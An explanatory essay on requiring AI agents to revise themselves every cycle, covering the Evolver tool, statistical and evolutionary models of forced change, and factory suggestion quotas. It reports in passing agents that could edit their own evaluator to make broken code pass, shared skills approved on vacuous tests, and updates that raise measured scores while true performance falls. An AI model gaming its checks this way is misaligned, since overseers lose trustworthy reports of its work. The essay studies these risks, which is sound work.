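# Mandatory self-improvement quotas for AI agents

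## What it means to require an agent to change itself every cycle

A mandatory self-improvement quota is an instruction that requires an AI agent to revise itself at regular intervals, whether or not anything has gone wrong. The agent may have to rewrite its own instructions, add a procedure to its notes, or alter the code that runs it. People who set such quotas want software to improve without a human having to notice a fault first. The worry is that the agent will make changes just to meet the quota, and that after a few hundred rounds nobody will be able to tell whether the changes made it better or only different. The main deployed example is Evolver, a tool released in February 2026.

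An agent here means a language model that has tools and chooses its own next step. *Wink* (Nanda, Khan and colleagues, 2026) studies the kind that writes software for engineers at Meta. It takes a request in plain language, reads files, generates code, calls a compiler, checks the result, and continues until it judges the task finished or hits a stopping condition.

The model inside an agent is a huge set of numerical weights, and changing them takes a training run. The rest of the agent is text and code, which engineers call the harness. It includes the prompts that describe the model's job, the tools the model can call, the memory it carries between sessions, and the control code that connects these parts. Many harnesses also contain skill documents, which are saved procedures ("to publish the site, run these commands in this order") that the agent consults and may edit. An agent with permission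 to write files can change any part of the harness in seconds.

In *Recursive Self-Improvement*, Schmid distinguishes self-improvement from ordinary work by whether the change persists. An agent that fixes code it wrote and reruns a test has improved an output, but it starts the next task unchanged. If it adds a tool or records a skill, it has changed the system that will handle future tasks.

A cycle is one pass of the loop in which an agent reviews itself and may be changed. The agent first reads logs of its recent work, looking for errors, complaints and slow spots, and then proposes an edit. A person or program tests the edited version, and a test called the acceptance gate determines whether it replaces the current version, called the incumbent. In an example from Schmid, an agent worked on its own harness this way for 17 hours, at a cost of about $50. Running the model Kimi K3, the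 harness went from solving 69 of 89 tasks to solving 79, because of better retries, loop detection and process handling.

A net gain of ten tasks can hide losses, since the new version may have solved fifteen more tasks and broken five. Each of those five is a regression, a task that the incumbent did correctly and the changed version gets wrong. The agent may also have tuned itself to the particular tasks it was given, so careful experimenters add a held-out test, which uses tasks that played no part in proposing or selecting the change. Schmid wants the evaluator out of the agent's reach altogether, since an agent that can edit the test can make broken code pass.

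### Reviewing, proposing and adopting

"Improve yourself every cycle" can mean three different things. A duty to review requires the agent to examine its record, but allows it to conclude that no change is needed. A duty to propose is a quota on proposals, so the agent must propose a change every cycle, though the gate may reject it. A duty to adopt is a quota on adopted changes, so some change must take effect every cycle and the current version is always replaced.

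In practice, far fewer changes are worth adopting than are proposed. Schmid describes autoresearch, Andrej Karpathy's system in which an agent edits the training code of a small language model, trains for a few minutes, and keeps the edit only if the model's error falls. About 700 experiments produced about 20 changes that transferred. They cut the time needed to reach the quality of GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, from 2.02 hours to 1.80. Autoresearch doesn't edit its own harness, but the same reasoning applies to agents that do. A rule requiring 700 proposals would have used some computing time, while a rule requiring 700 adoptions would have mixed the 20 good changes with hundreds of others.

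A no-change option explicitly permits an agent to end a cycle with its current version untouched. Under a quota on proposals, the current version survives only if the proposal loses, which depends on the gate that evaluates it. If the gate checks only that the new version runs without errors, nearly any harmless edit will pass, and the quota on proposals becomes a quota on adopted changes, though nobody chose that.

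### What can go wrong, and how to measure it

Churn is change that later edits soon reverse or overwrite, or that replaces one version with another that is no better. One measure is the share of adopted changes in the log that disappear within a fixed number of cycles, such as ten. Comparing the versions before and after each change on a held-out test will identify the replacements that brought no improvement. Programmers often use "churn" to mean the number of lines changed, which is easier to collect but much less informative, because a rewrite that repairs a serious fault can produce the same count as one that shuffles paragraphs.

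A cosmetic edit alters wording or form and leaves behaviour the same. Detecting one is harder than it sounds, because a language model can give different answers to the same input on different runs. The tester first has to run the incumbent several times to see how far its scores wander, and then run the edited version. If the difference falls inside that range, the edit is cosmetic as far as the test can tell. (A small test will put some real changes in this bin too.)

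Complexity growth is the build-up of rules, text or code over successive changes. It is easy to measure in words of instruction, number of skill documents, lines of code, or the amount of text the model must read before it starts work. Growth is not a fault in itself, since a tool that does more usually needs more code, but it suggests a problem when a harness keeps growing while its held-out scores stay flat.

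Specification drift is the gradual movement of an agent's instructions or behaviour away from what its designers intended. Comparing each version with the previous one will miss it. If each cycle keeps 99% of the intended behaviour, most tests could not detect the change in a single cycle, yet after 50 cycles only about 60% remains (0.99 to the power of 50 is 0.605). So the tester has to keep the original specification where the agent cannot edit it and score every version against it.

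Coding researchers also use "specification drift" more broadly. Nanda and colleagues use it for any departure from what a user asked for, including one within a single session. They divide it into failure to follow instructions, which a language model classifier flagged in 15.95% of roughly 43,000 sessions sampled over five weeks, and unrequested changes, which it flagged in 6.62%. They required the classifier to be right in at least 80% of the cases it flagged, so up to a fifth of these may be false alarms. The figures cover agents that strayed from a request, not agents that rewrote their standing instructions. The category of unrequested changes is also hard to apply to self-revision under a quota, because the instructions themselves require edits that no user asked for.

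### Evolver

EvoMap's *Evolver* (2026), the project's public page, dates the first release to 1 February 2026 and carries the motto "Evolution is not optional. Adapt or die." In each cycle, Evolver scans a folder of logs for error patterns and other signals. It then picks the stored "Gene" (a strategy for a class of problems) or "Capsule" (a saved solution to a particular problem) that best fits those signals. Finally, it outputs a prompt to guide the next change and records the event for later audit.

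Users choose a preset that sets the mix of aims. The default, "balanced", gives 50% to innovation, 30% to optimization and 20% to repair. "Innovate" changes the split to 80%, 15% and 5%, and "harden" changes it to 20%, 40% and 40%. "Repair-only", which EvoMap recommends for emergencies, still gives 20% to optimization. Every preset divides the full 100% among these three aims and reserves no share for making no change.

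Descriptions of Evolver conflict on whether it changes code itself. In *capability-evolver*, an earlier skill text for the agent platform OpenClaw, a run without flags counts as "fully automated mode (Mad Dog Mode)" and executes changes immediately. EvoMap now describes the tool as "a prompt generator, not a code patcher" that does not automatically edit source code. An early changelog, which survives in a copy of the project named *Capability Evolver*, partly reconciles the two. Version 1.4.1 added an "execute-by-default bridge", which means that after writing its prompt, Evolver also emits a command to start a second agent. If the host program acts on the command, that agent carries out the prompt and edits the code. The distinction may matter little to a user whose files have changed. A security review, ClawHub's *Evomap Evolver*, faults the skill for "inconsistent disclosure around code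 changes".

In the versions of Evolver whose code is open to inspection, a cycle can end with no change. *evolution cycle*, a documentation page that quotes the code, shows the loop backing off when the machine is overloaded, when more than ten user sessions are active, or when the previous change is still waiting for its final check. *Behind EvoMap* (Ye, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) explains that after an edit, the agent runs the validation commands attached to the chosen Gene and reverts the edit if any of them fails. So Evolver does not impose a strict quota on adopted changes.

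Those versions have no way to conclude that nothing needs doing. The record format in *protocol spec* requires every cycle to state an intent, which must be repair, optimize or innovate. *capability-evolver* has a rule for when no errors turn up: "If Stable -> Forced Optimization (Refactor/Innovate)". According to the changelog in *Capability Evolver*, a "stable success plateau" is one of the opportunity signals that automatically trigger innovation from version 1.6.0 onward.

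Evolver's code detects cycles that change nothing and mostly treats them as a sign of a problem. Four empty cycles among the last eight trigger an "empty cycle loop" warning. Five in a row switch the system to a "steady state", which allots more to repair and less to innovation, but still nothing to rest.

The closest option to making no change is a fourth intent, "explore", in which the agent looks for opportunities and makes "no premature edits". EvoMap's *Releases* (2026) reports that this intent had been in the code for months, with a 10% share of the balanced preset, but the prompt offered the model only the other three. Agents could not choose it until a fix on 16 May 2026. Exploring still means returning with new signals or a low-risk discovery to store. EvoMap now distributes the core modules in obfuscated form, so we cannot establish whether the current release lets an agent simply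 decline.

This evidence suggests that Evolver's quota applies to proposals, and its practical effect depends on the validation gate. The validation commands check that a change works but need not compare it with the current version, so a cosmetic edit can pass. Often they do not even check that the change works. Ye and colleagues examined about 1.5 million Genes and Capsules on EvoMap's sharing network, from a 47-day window in February and March 2026. They found that over 84% of approved items had passed on vacuous tests, such as a command that only prints a line of text, and that 98% of the items were never reused. The reuse figure is weaker evidence about quotas than it looks, because the network also encourages overproduction by awarding agents credits for publishing. Both figures cover only what agents chose to share, and private edits may have had better tests.

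EvoMap's own records contain some direct evidence of wasted changes. During one development period in May 2026, the continuous loop independently rebuilt work already under way in two open pull requests (changes that developers had submitted for review). The developers responded with a rule that rolls back a cycle if at least 70% of the files it changed are also changed in an open pull request. An earlier release had added an "innovation cooldown" to keep the agent from innovating on the same module in consecutive cycles, probably because it had been doing so.

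### The case for a quota

EvoMap's *Evolution Mechanism* bases its general case for self-evolution on biology, describing it as continuous optimization through variation, selection and inheritance, as in living organisms. The practical reasons are easier to assess, and the first is to prevent complacency. An agent that reviews itself and may answer "all fine" can easily give that answer every time, even when it has overlooked a fault. Requiring a proposal at least gives the gate something to test. The autoresearch figures give this some support. Roughly one in 35 attempts succeeded, so an agent free to stop when it ran out of promising ideas might well have stopped early. However, a quota can only worsen the opposite failing, action bias, which is a tendency to act when leaving things alone would be right.

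Quotas also keep a loop from stalling. Evolver's code forces a switch to innovation after three failed repairs in a row, and early versions did the same when repairs made up half of the last eight cycles. Changing approach makes sense when the loop is stuck, since an agent that has tried the same fix three times is unlikely to succeed on the fourth. But that is no reason to force a change on an agent whose recent cycles all went well.

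The remaining reason is exploration. A system that accepts only immediate gains can get stuck at a local optimum, where every small edit makes things worse even though a much better design exists further away. Evolver therefore adds randomness to its choice of Gene, with an intensity of 1 divided by the square root of the number of Genes in the pool. The intensity is 0.2 with 25 Genes and 0.1 with 100, so an agent with fewer strategies chooses more randomly.

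Of the three reasons, exploration comes closest to justifying forced adoption, because the route to a better design may pass through a worse one, and a rule that rejects every worse version would block it. But an agent can build on a weaker version without deploying it. The Darwin Gödel Machine, a research system whose agents rewrite their own code, does this by keeping an archive of earlier versions from which new ones can branch.

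## What mathematical models predict about forced change

Suppose an agent proposes one edit per cycle, and each edit changes its score by a random amount drawn from a normal distribution with mean −1 and standard deviation 3. The average edit does slight harm, but about 37% of edits help. Under a quota on adopted changes, the agent takes every edit and loses 1 point per cycle on average. If it instead adopts only the edits that help and otherwise keeps its current version, it gains about 0.76 points on average in the first cycle.

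To derive the 0.76, replace every negative d with zero and take the average, which mathematicians write as E[max(0, d)]. Let μ be the mean and σ the standard deviation, and write d as μ + σz, where z is a standard normal variable. Only edits with z above −μ/σ count. The μ part contributes μ times the probability of such an edit, which is Φ(μ/σ), where Φ(x) is the chance that z falls below x. The σz part contributes σ times the integral of zφ(z) over the same range, where φ is the height of the bell curve. That integral equals φ(μ/σ), so:

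E[max(0, d)] = μΦ(μ/σ) + σφ(μ/σ)

Here μ/σ is −1/3, which makes Φ 0.369 and φ 0.377. The total is −0.369 + 1.132, or 0.763.

The numbers are invented, and a 37% success rate is high compared with autoresearch, where about 1 in 35 experiments succeeded. But the direction of the comparison doesn't depend on them. Since max(0, d) is never smaller than d, an agent that measures d correctly can't do worse on average by having a no-change option, whatever the distribution of edits. This follows from arithmetic, so it applies to language-model agents too. Even if the average edit were worth +1, compulsory adoption would gain 1 point per cycle and optional adoption would gain 1.76. The only downside of a quota on proposals in this model is the computing time it uses, because the gate rejects every bad edit.

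The calculation assumes that the gate measures d perfectly and that the odds stay the same from cycle to cycle, but neither is true of a real agent. With constant odds, an agent would gain 76 points in 100 cycles, but on most tests it would reach the maximum score well before that.

### Noisy tests and the optimizer's curse

The first case is imperfect measurement, in which the test returns d plus a random error with mean zero and the gate adopts any edit with a positive result. The same integral, with the error added, gives the average gain per cycle, counting a rejected edit as zero.

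| Standard deviation of the test's error | Gain according to the test | True gain | True gain with a corrected threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.76 | 0.76 | 0.76 |
| 3 | 1.24 | 0.42 | 0.44 |
| 6 | 2.21 | 0.09 | 0.18 |
| 9 | 3.31 | −0.08 | 0.07 |

When the measurement error is as large as the real spread of the edits, the measured gain is about three times the true one. At an error of 9, the gate does net harm, even though measured progress is highest there. The gate still does much better than compulsory adoption, which loses 1 point per cycle.

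Errors of this size are realistic for a small benchmark. An agent that solves each of 89 tasks with probability 0.8 will get about 71 right, with a standard deviation of 3.8 from run to run. The difference between two runs then has a standard deviation of 5.3, even if nobody has touched the agent. (Many tasks are less of a coin toss than that, which would bring the figure down.)

The gap between measured and true gain is an instance of the optimizer's curse, a term Smith and Winkler (2006) introduced to decision analysis in *The optimizer's curse*. They proved that anyone who picks the option with the highest estimated value and takes that estimate at face value should expect disappointment, even if every estimate is unbiased, because the highest estimate is usually partly due to luck. If three edits have no effect and each is scored with an error of standard deviation 1, the best score averages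 0.85, and at least one score is above zero seven times in eight. With ten such edits, the best score averages 1.54. A gate that compares these scores with an incumbent at zero will keep adopting cosmetic edits as improvements.

After Smith and Winkler corrected the simulation figures in their paper in 2007, the results still showed that expected disappointment shrinks as the true values of the alternatives move apart. The optimizer's curse is therefore worst among options of nearly equal value. A mature agent that has to keep editing probably produces mostly options like these.

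Smith and Winkler propose a Bayesian remedy, which adjusts each estimate toward what past experience would suggest before acting on it. In the example, this means adopting an edit only if its measured gain exceeds 1 point when the error is 3, 4 points when it is 6, or 9 points when it is 9. The last column of the table shows the results. The correction requires an estimate of how edits usually turn out, which a log of past cycles could supply. Statistical acceptance gates apply the same caution in other ways. At an error of 9, the corrected gate adopts only about 15% of edits, so most cycles have to end with no change.

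### Correcting a process that is already stable

An agent can also go wrong before it compares any versions, by treating an unlucky result as a fault to fix. W. Edwards Deming, an American writer on quality control, taught this by having someone drop marbles through a funnel at a target and decide after each drop whether to move the funnel. *Deming's Quality Experiments Revisited* (Olsen, 2007) sets out the rules Deming compared for moving the funnel.

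The target is at zero, and each marble lands at the funnel's position plus a random error e. The errors are independent and have variance σ². If nobody moves the funnel, the landing points also have variance σ².

Now suppose the operator moves the funnel after every drop to cancel the last miss. The first marble lands at e₁, so the operator shifts the funnel to −e₁, and the second marble lands at e₂ − e₁. The operator then shifts the funnel by −(e₂ − e₁), which puts it at −e₂, and the third marble lands at e₃ − e₂. From the second drop on, each landing point is the difference of two independent errors, so its variance is 2σ², twice what it would be if the operator had left the funnel alone.

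Moving the funnel directly over the last landing point after each drop is worse. The marbles land at e₁, then e₁ + e₂, then e₁ + e₂ + e₃, which is a random walk with variance kσ² after k drops. After 100 drops, the typical miss is ten times what it would have been if the operator had left the funnel alone. Olsen's industrial example is a worker who matches each piece, in colour for instance, to the one before instead of to the original sample. Singer and Ben-Gal (2007), in *The Funnel Experiment*, report the same two results from an earlier analysis by Boardman and Boardman.

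The funnel applies to language-model agents only by analogy. An agent that fails one task through bad luck and adds an instruction to prevent that failure resembles the operator who cancels the last miss. An agent that rewrites its instructions from the previous rewrite, without consulting the original specification, resembles the operator who aims at the last hit, and its drift from the specification could grow like a random walk. The factor of two doesn't carry over, because instructions aren't points on a line and an edit is rarely equal and opposite to an error. But the mechanism behind it still applies, because a correction that responds to noise adds that noise to the system.

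Smaller corrections increase the variance less. If the operator cancels only a fraction g of each miss, the long-run variance is 2σ²/(2 − g). Cancelling a fifth of each miss raises the variance by about 11%, compared with 100% for cancelling the whole miss.

Deming's lesson depends on the process being stable, and MacGregor (1990), in *A Different View of the Funnel Experiment*, objected that many processes aren't. He pointed out that the situations in which active control adds variance don't often occur in the continuous process industries, where active control had worked very well for decades. Active control can reduce variance when a process drifts. Suppose the funnel also slips between drops by a random amount whose standard deviation is half that of the marble's own error, σ. If the funnel is left alone, the variance after t slips is σ²(1 + t/4). If an operator moves the funnel to cancel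 each miss, the variance stays at 2.25σ². The two are equal after five slips, and from the sixth onward the operator's adjustments give the lower variance.

Frequent revision is easier to justify for an agent whose tasks, tools or users keep changing, but that doesn't justify revising on a schedule. Singer and Ben-Gal describe Box and Kramer's compromise of adjusting a process only when monitoring signals that it has gone out of control. Evolver does nearly the reverse, since a "stable success plateau" is one of its triggers for innovation.

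### Small edits near an optimum

The assumption of constant odds is harder to fix, because doing so requires a theory of how edits get better or worse as the agent improves. The biologist Ronald Fisher published such a theory for organisms in 1930. *Model genotype–phenotype mappings and the algorithmic structure of evolution* describes his model, in which an organism is a point in a space with one dimension per trait. Fitness depends only on the organism's distance from the best possible point. A mutation moves the organism a given distance in a random direction.

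An organism has n traits and is a distance z from the optimum. If a mutation of size r moves it a distance c toward the optimum and the rest sideways, its new squared distance from the optimum is z² − 2zc + r². The mutation helps only if c exceeds r²/(2z), because the movement toward the optimum must more than offset the distance added by the sideways movement. With many traits, c is roughly normal with mean zero and standard deviation r/√n, so the chance that a mutation helps is about 1 − Φ(r√n/(2z)).

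To turn this into points, let the score be minus half the squared distance, the convention in *Module-Selection Balance in the Evolution of Modular Organisms*. The average mutation then changes the score by −r²/2, with a standard deviation of zr/√n, and the formula for E[max(0, d)] applies as before. For 100 traits and a distance of 10:

| Size of edit | Chance that it helps | Average change if compulsory | Average gain if optional |
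|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 48% | −0.005 | 0.04 |
| 1 | 31% | −0.5 | 0.20 |
| 2 | 16% | −2 | 0.17 |
| 4 | 2% | −8 | 0.03 |

An agent that must adopt an edit does the least harm by choosing the smallest one it can find. Making the edit ten times smaller cuts the expected loss a hundredfold. If the agent may decline, tiny edits are a poor choice because they often help, but only slightly, and the best size is about 1.2. The quota therefore affects which kind of edit is worth making as well as how many are made. An agent that understood its position would rightly meet a quota on adopted changes with cosmetic edits.

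The pressure toward small edits increases as the agent improves. At a distance of 1 from the peak, an edit of size 0.1 helps 31% of the time, while an edit of size 1 helps less than once in a million tries. *The Evolution of Fitness Landscapes*, a review of such models, similarly notes that large mutations almost always harm organisms near the peak.

The model also shows that the opening calculation applies at only one distance from the optimum. With 100 traits again, a mean of −1 and a standard deviation of 3 correspond to edits of size 1.4 at a distance of about 21. Halving the distance lowers the standard deviation to 1.5, which cuts the optional gain from 0.76 to 0.23. The optional gain therefore shrinks as the agent approaches the optimum, while the compulsory loss stays at 1 point per cycle.

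Adding traits also makes an edit less likely to help. An edit of size 1 at a distance of 10 from the optimum helps 31% of the time with 100 traits, but only 16% of the time with 400. Biologists call the resulting slowdown in adaptation the "cost of complexity". If something similar holds for agents, a harness that has grown through many forced additions is also harder to improve. According to *Fisher's Geometric Model with a Moving Optimum*, however, greater complexity leads to larger steps when the optimum moves and smaller ones when it is fixed. That fits MacGregor's objection to the funnel, because the advice to make tiny edits or none depends on the target being fixed.

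Fisher's model is also an analogy, and a looser one than the funnel. A language model reads error logs and chooses its edits, so they should be more likely to help than the random changes in Fisher's model. There is also no obvious way to measure the size of a text edit. Deleting "not" from an instruction changes only one word but can reverse what the agent does.

### Whether the incumbent may survive

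Evolutionary algorithms search for good solutions by making altered copies, testing them and keeping the best. Their designers have to decide whether the current solution may survive a round in which every copy is worse, much as the designers of a quota have to decide whether to allow a no-change option. Doerr (2020), in *Does Comma Selection Help To Cope With Local Optima?*, defines both choices. Under plus selection, the parent competes with its offspring and stays if it beats them all. Under comma selection, the best offspring replaces the parent, even if that offspring is worse.

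Comma selection resembles a quota on adopted changes with one difference, which is that the algorithm usually makes several offspring and picks among them. This matters a great deal. In the opening example, an agent that must adopt its only proposal loses 1 point. If it draws up two proposals and must adopt the better one, it gains 0.69 on average, compared with 1.36 if it may also reject both. With ten proposals the two rules come within a hundredth of a point of each other, at about 3.6, because the chance that all ten are harmful is only 1%. (All this assumes perfect measurement. With a noisy test, choosing among ten also makes the optimizer's curse worse.)

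To find how many offspring comma selection needs, theorists usually begin with OneMax, a problem in which a solution is a string of n bits and the score is the number of ones. Each offspring is a copy of the parent in which every bit flips with probability 1/n. Rowe and Sudholt found the threshold for the version with a single parent. Doerr reports this threshold as the logarithm of n to the base e/(e − 1), which is about 2.18 times the natural logarithm of n, or about 15 offspring for 1,000 bits. If the number of offspring falls short by a fixed percentage, the running time grows faster than any power of n, according to the lower bound in *Exponential Upper Bounds for the Runtime of Randomized Search Heuristics* (2020).

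The threshold depends on whether the offspring include an unchanged copy of the parent. An offspring has no flipped bits with probability (1 − 1/n)ⁿ, which is about 1/e, or 37%, so the chance that none of λ offspring is a copy is about 0.632 to the power λ. *Self-Adjusting Evolutionary Algorithms Are Slow on Multimodal Landscapes* (Lengler and Sturm, 2024) bounds this chance in the same way. Near the optimum, almost every altered string is worse than the parent, so this is roughly the chance that the algorithm moves to a worse string in a given round. Progress there is also slow, because each offspring has only about a 1/(en) chance of fixing the last wrong bit. Setting the chance of moving to a worse string equal to 1/n and solving for λ gives 2.18 ln n, which is Rowe and Sudholt's threshold.

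So comma selection makes good progress once the offspring nearly always include an identical copy of the parent, which can replace the discarded original. A quota that forbade such copies would be far harsher. Suppose that every offspring has to flip exactly one bit, and that the algorithm makes 15 offspring per round on a string of 1,000 bits. With one bit wrong, the chance that some offspring fixes it is 1.5%, and otherwise the best offspring is worse than the parent. Improvement and decline become equally likely at about 45 wrong bits, and the search stays around that level indefinitely.

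For agents, cosmetic edits can serve as the copy, letting an agent meet a quota on adopted changes without losing its best version. Letting the agent skip the cycle would be simpler. Cosmetic edits also add text and make the log harder to read, drawbacks that the mathematics of bit strings doesn't account for.

### Does forced change escape local optima?

The strongest reason for forcing adoption was that making an agent accept a change that lowers its performance might move it off a local optimum. Evolutionary theorists have debated this idea for years, and the results depend on which changes can follow the first one.

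Jägersküpper and Storch's *When the plus strategy performs better than the comma strategy* presents a problem on which forced change performs better. Its function, CLIFF, counts the ones in a string of n bits until about two-thirds of the bits are ones, then subtracts n/3 points and resumes counting. Plus selection climbs to the edge of this drop and stops, because only a single mutation that flips about a third of the bits can beat the score there. Comma selection sometimes produces no copy of the parent among its offspring, so it steps over the edge and can climb from there to the global optimum.

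Doerr shows that comma selection with λ offspring, where λ is at least 5 ln n, needs at most on the order of exp(5λ) evaluations on average, while plus selection almost always needs at least n to the power n/4. At the best λ, the guarantee for comma selection is n²⁵. Ignoring constants, the two figures are equal at n = 100, where both are 10⁵⁰. Comma selection has the better figure only above that length, and the gap is enormous for long strings. The guarantee may well be too pessimistic. The known lower limit for comma selection with a fixed number of offspring, as Lengler and Sturm cite it, is about n to the power 3.98.

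Doerr replied to the general argument with a more standard test problem, the jump function. Its score rises with the number of ones until k bits remain wrong, then falls with each further correct bit until the string is perfect. He proved that comma selection is no faster than plus selection on this problem for all reasonable settings, apart from lower-order terms. Comma selection can move down into the valley, but improvements from there lead back to where it started. To cross, it still has to flip all k wrong bits at once. For a string of n bits, this succeeds about once in nᵏ attempts, or once in a million or more attempts for 100 bits and a valley of width 3.

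CLIFF is easier than the jump function because, past the drop, moving uphill leads toward the optimum. Doerr suspects that hard practical problems look more like the jump function, but he leaves the reader to judge and doesn't advise against comma selection in general.

Newer work partly restores the case for comma selection. *Comma Selection Outperforms Plus Selection on OneMax with Randomly Planted Optima*, by Jorritsma, Lengler and Sudholt, introduced a version of OneMax in which a small random fraction of strings receive a fitness bonus. If every bonus is the same size, plus selection loses time because it can leave one string with a bonus only for another. *Plus Strategies are Exponentially Slower for Planted Optima of Random Height*, by Lengler, Schiller and Sieberling (2024), lets the size of the bonus vary. Plus selection then replaces each string with one that has a slightly larger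 bonus, often moving away from the true optimum. For common distributions of the bonus, such as the normal and the exponential, its running time grows faster than any power of n. Comma selection still needs only about n log n evaluations if λ is in the right range.

This is the best mathematical argument for forced adoption, and it applies fairly directly to agents. The bonus is fixed, so testing the same string again gives the same inflated score. A harness that happens to suit a fixed benchmark has the same kind of bonus, and an agent that accepts only higher scores could keep that harness for a long time. But the problem is in the benchmark, and a held-out test would remove much of the bonus without forcing the agent to adopt anything. An archive like the Darwin Gödel Machine's would also give the search other starting points.

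The range of λ in which forced change helps is also narrow. With too few offspring, comma selection loses its progress. With too many, the offspring nearly always include a copy of the parent, so comma selection behaves like plus selection. Lengler and Sturm tested whether an algorithm could find the right number by adding offspring whenever it stopped improving. On the problem with equal bonuses, this made it as slow as plus selection, because the extra offspring nearly always included a copy of the parent and the algorithm stayed stuck. An agent that responds to a plateau by drafting more proposals per cycle may stay stuck for the same reason.

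### Changing only on proof

A quota makes change the default. The Gödel machine, a program design that the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed in 2003, leaves its code unchanged by default. It may rewrite any part of that code, including the part that searches for rewrites, but only after it has found a proof that the rewrite raises its expected utility. Moser, Frolov and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Self-Improvement Problem* that a machine that waits for proof will miss infinitely many true improvements, because a program can list every improvement that a fixed proof system can establish, but no program can list every true improvement.

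For language-model agents, the Gödel machine is an ideal rather than a design anyone could follow, because nobody knows how to prove that a new paragraph in a prompt raises expected utility. Even the ideal has a gap, because a proof that utility will rise is only as useful as the measure of utility it relies on. *On the Statistical Limits of Self-Improving Agents* (Wang, Dorchen and Jin, 2025) models a learner that changes itself only when it can prove an immediate gain in utility, which may depend on how well the learner fits the limited data it has seen.

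Wang and colleagues give the example of a learner that sorts numbers into two classes with a polynomial and may raise the polynomial's degree by one whenever that increases utility. A polynomial of higher degree can always fit the existing data at least as well. If utility keeps rewarding the extra flexibility and nothing caps the degree, each step provably increases utility, but the learner ends up with a family of curves so flexible that no fixed amount of data can guarantee good predictions on new cases. They prove that such guarantees survive if and only if the complexity of everything the learner could turn itself into stays bounded. They recommend accepting a change only if it improves results on separate validation data by a set margin and keeps complexity below a cap that depends on the amount of data.

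Their theorem concerns statistical learners, so applying it to an agent that accumulates skill documents is again an analogy. It still gives a reason to treat growing complexity as a hazard in itself, even when each addition has passed a test.

Moser and colleagues study automatic gates in general. They treat an agent as a computer program, and a harness with its model is one, so their results apply more directly than the others. Their main theorem is that no gate that always reaches a decision can accept every true improvement and reject everything else. The proof constructs a program that runs the gate on its own code, then behaves badly if accepted and well if rejected. Real agents are unlikely to contain anything so contrived. A gate can avoid the problem by considering a fixed number of proposals and running each for a fixed time, but its guarantees then cover only the score it can measure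 within those limits.

For this bounded case, Moser and colleagues give a procedure that tries each proposal in turn and returns the first one that beats the incumbent. If none does, it returns a symbol meaning "no improvement found". The guarantee depends on this option to make no change. Under a quota on adopted changes, if no proposal beat the incumbent, the procedure would have to adopt one that had failed its test.

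Being able to reject updates isn't enough to guarantee improvement. Moser and colleagues construct a series of updates in which the measured score rises every time and the true score falls every time. For example, suppose a program is tested on ten tasks with a time limit. It solves all ten correctly but too slowly, so its measured score is 0 and its true score is 10. The first update makes the program fast on one task but makes it give a wrong answer on another. The measured score rises to 1, so the gate accepts the update, even though the true score has fallen to 9. Each further update does the same with another pair of tasks. After five updates, the measured score has risen from 0 to 5 and the true score has fallen from 10 to 5.

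Each update in the series passes the gate because it does improve the measured score. The losses are all on tasks that the old program solved too slowly to get credit for, so they don't count as regressions in the test. The construction proves that this can happen but doesn't estimate how often it does. A loop that must meet a quota of proposals could go through such a series faster than one that proposes changes only when something is wrong, because it runs more candidates through the same incomplete test.

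Moser and colleagues suggest keeping the short time limit for everyday cycles and occasionally repeating the evaluation with a much longer one. In the example, a long enough run after the first update would reveal the fall from 10 to 9. They do not settle how much damage could build up between long evaluations if the system proposing the updates adapts to the evaluation schedule.

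## What happens in organizations that must keep changing

Managers pressed employees to keep changing things long before anyone asked software to do so. Few workplaces have a gate as clean as the ones in the models. The closest match to a quota on proposals is the employee suggestion programme. The best-known programmes belong to Japanese manufacturers that practise kaizen, which means improving work continually through small changes, many of them suggested by workers.

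### Suggestion quotas in factories

Kaizen developed partly from an American quota. After the Second World War, the US occupation authorities brought a wartime training scheme for supervisors to Japan. Participants had to write up an improvement to get a certificate for its course on job methods, according to MIT Sloan Management Review's *America's Most Successful Export to Japan*. Each supervisor had to do this only once. By 1986, Japanese employees were sending their companies almost 48 million proposals a year, while American employees sent about one million. The gap doesn't prove that suggestions made Japanese firms successful, since a prosperous firm that guarantees jobs will also find it easier to collect suggestions.

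Toyota (1973) counted 789 suggestions in 1951, the first year of its programme, and 50,000 in 1970. It expected more than 250,000 in 1973 from 43,000 employees, and said it was adopting over 70% of them. By 1986 the yearly count had reached 2.65 million. Toyota's *Total Quality Management (TQM)*, a company history, lists an annual prize from 1972 for the division with the most suggestions per person, and another for the division that won the most award money per person.

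In the 1980s, competition between Toyota's plant divisions intensified. Masahiko Suzuki, a kaizen expert at the company, recalls in Toyota Times' *Making Work More Fun and Fruitful* (2024) that the competition "emphasized quantity over quality" and that Toyota changed the suggestion system as a result. In 2023, employees submitted about 810,000 suggestions, less than a third of the 1986 figure.

This is an example of Goodhart's law. In 1975, the British economist Charles Goodhart observed that a statistic that reliably tracks something tends to stop doing so once people use it for control. The number of suggestions was a fair sign of how much thought workers gave to their jobs until divisions began competing over it. Divisions could then raise the number without thinking any harder, for example by submitting one idea as three.

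Toyota's divisions were competing for a prize, but some organizations require a set number of ideas. A reader's comment on Lean Blog's *Why Setting Targets for the Number of Kaizen Ideas Usually Backfires* (2011) describes one where employees met the target mostly with worthless ideas and a few good ones. The organization had to create a separate unit to log and sort them all, and some employees grew angry because nobody got round to acting on theirs. This is one person's recollection, without figures, but it suggests that quotas can take up reviewers' time as well as the computing time included in the models. When people have to review the proposals, trivial ones also delay the good ones. An agent whose changes need human approval could likewise overwhelm its reviewers.

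Other readers of the same post had seen targets work. One described a car-parts supplier whose employees had each averaged 30 to 50 improvements a year for almost 15 years. The firm set a goal and rewarded employees with up to a day's leave per quarter, but it had since decided to ask for fewer improvements and look harder for root causes. Another reader runs workshops in which seven people each propose one idea in each of seven rounds. The target is 49 ideas, groups usually pass 60, and more than half of the participants reportedly keep proposing ideas afterwards. These accounts come from people who run such programmes, so they deserve the same caution as the negative ones.

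Mark Graban, the consultant who writes Lean Blog, bases his objection to targets on Deming, who used his funnel experiment to warn against correcting a stable process and told managers to replace numerical quotas with leadership. If suggestions are scarce, managers should find out what stops people from making them. Graban accepts counting suggestions afterwards, because the count gives some indication of how the workplace is running. But a workplace may be unable to meet a target honestly, and employees then comply only on paper. He also argues that quotas erode people's own wish to improve their work, which may have no counterpart in software. His argument about measurement still applies to agents, because an operator can log how many changes an agent adopts, and investigate when the number looks odd, without giving the agent a target.

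Toyota still counts suggestions, but mainly to train beginners. Employees in their first two years win a Rookie Award if they make at least 36 suggestions in a year. The programme also requires checks, which a bare target does not. An employee tries the improvement and checks the result before filling in the form. A supervisor then goes to see it before setting a reward of 500 to 200,000 yen. Since 2019 the reward has depended on scores for the outcome and for the thought behind the idea.

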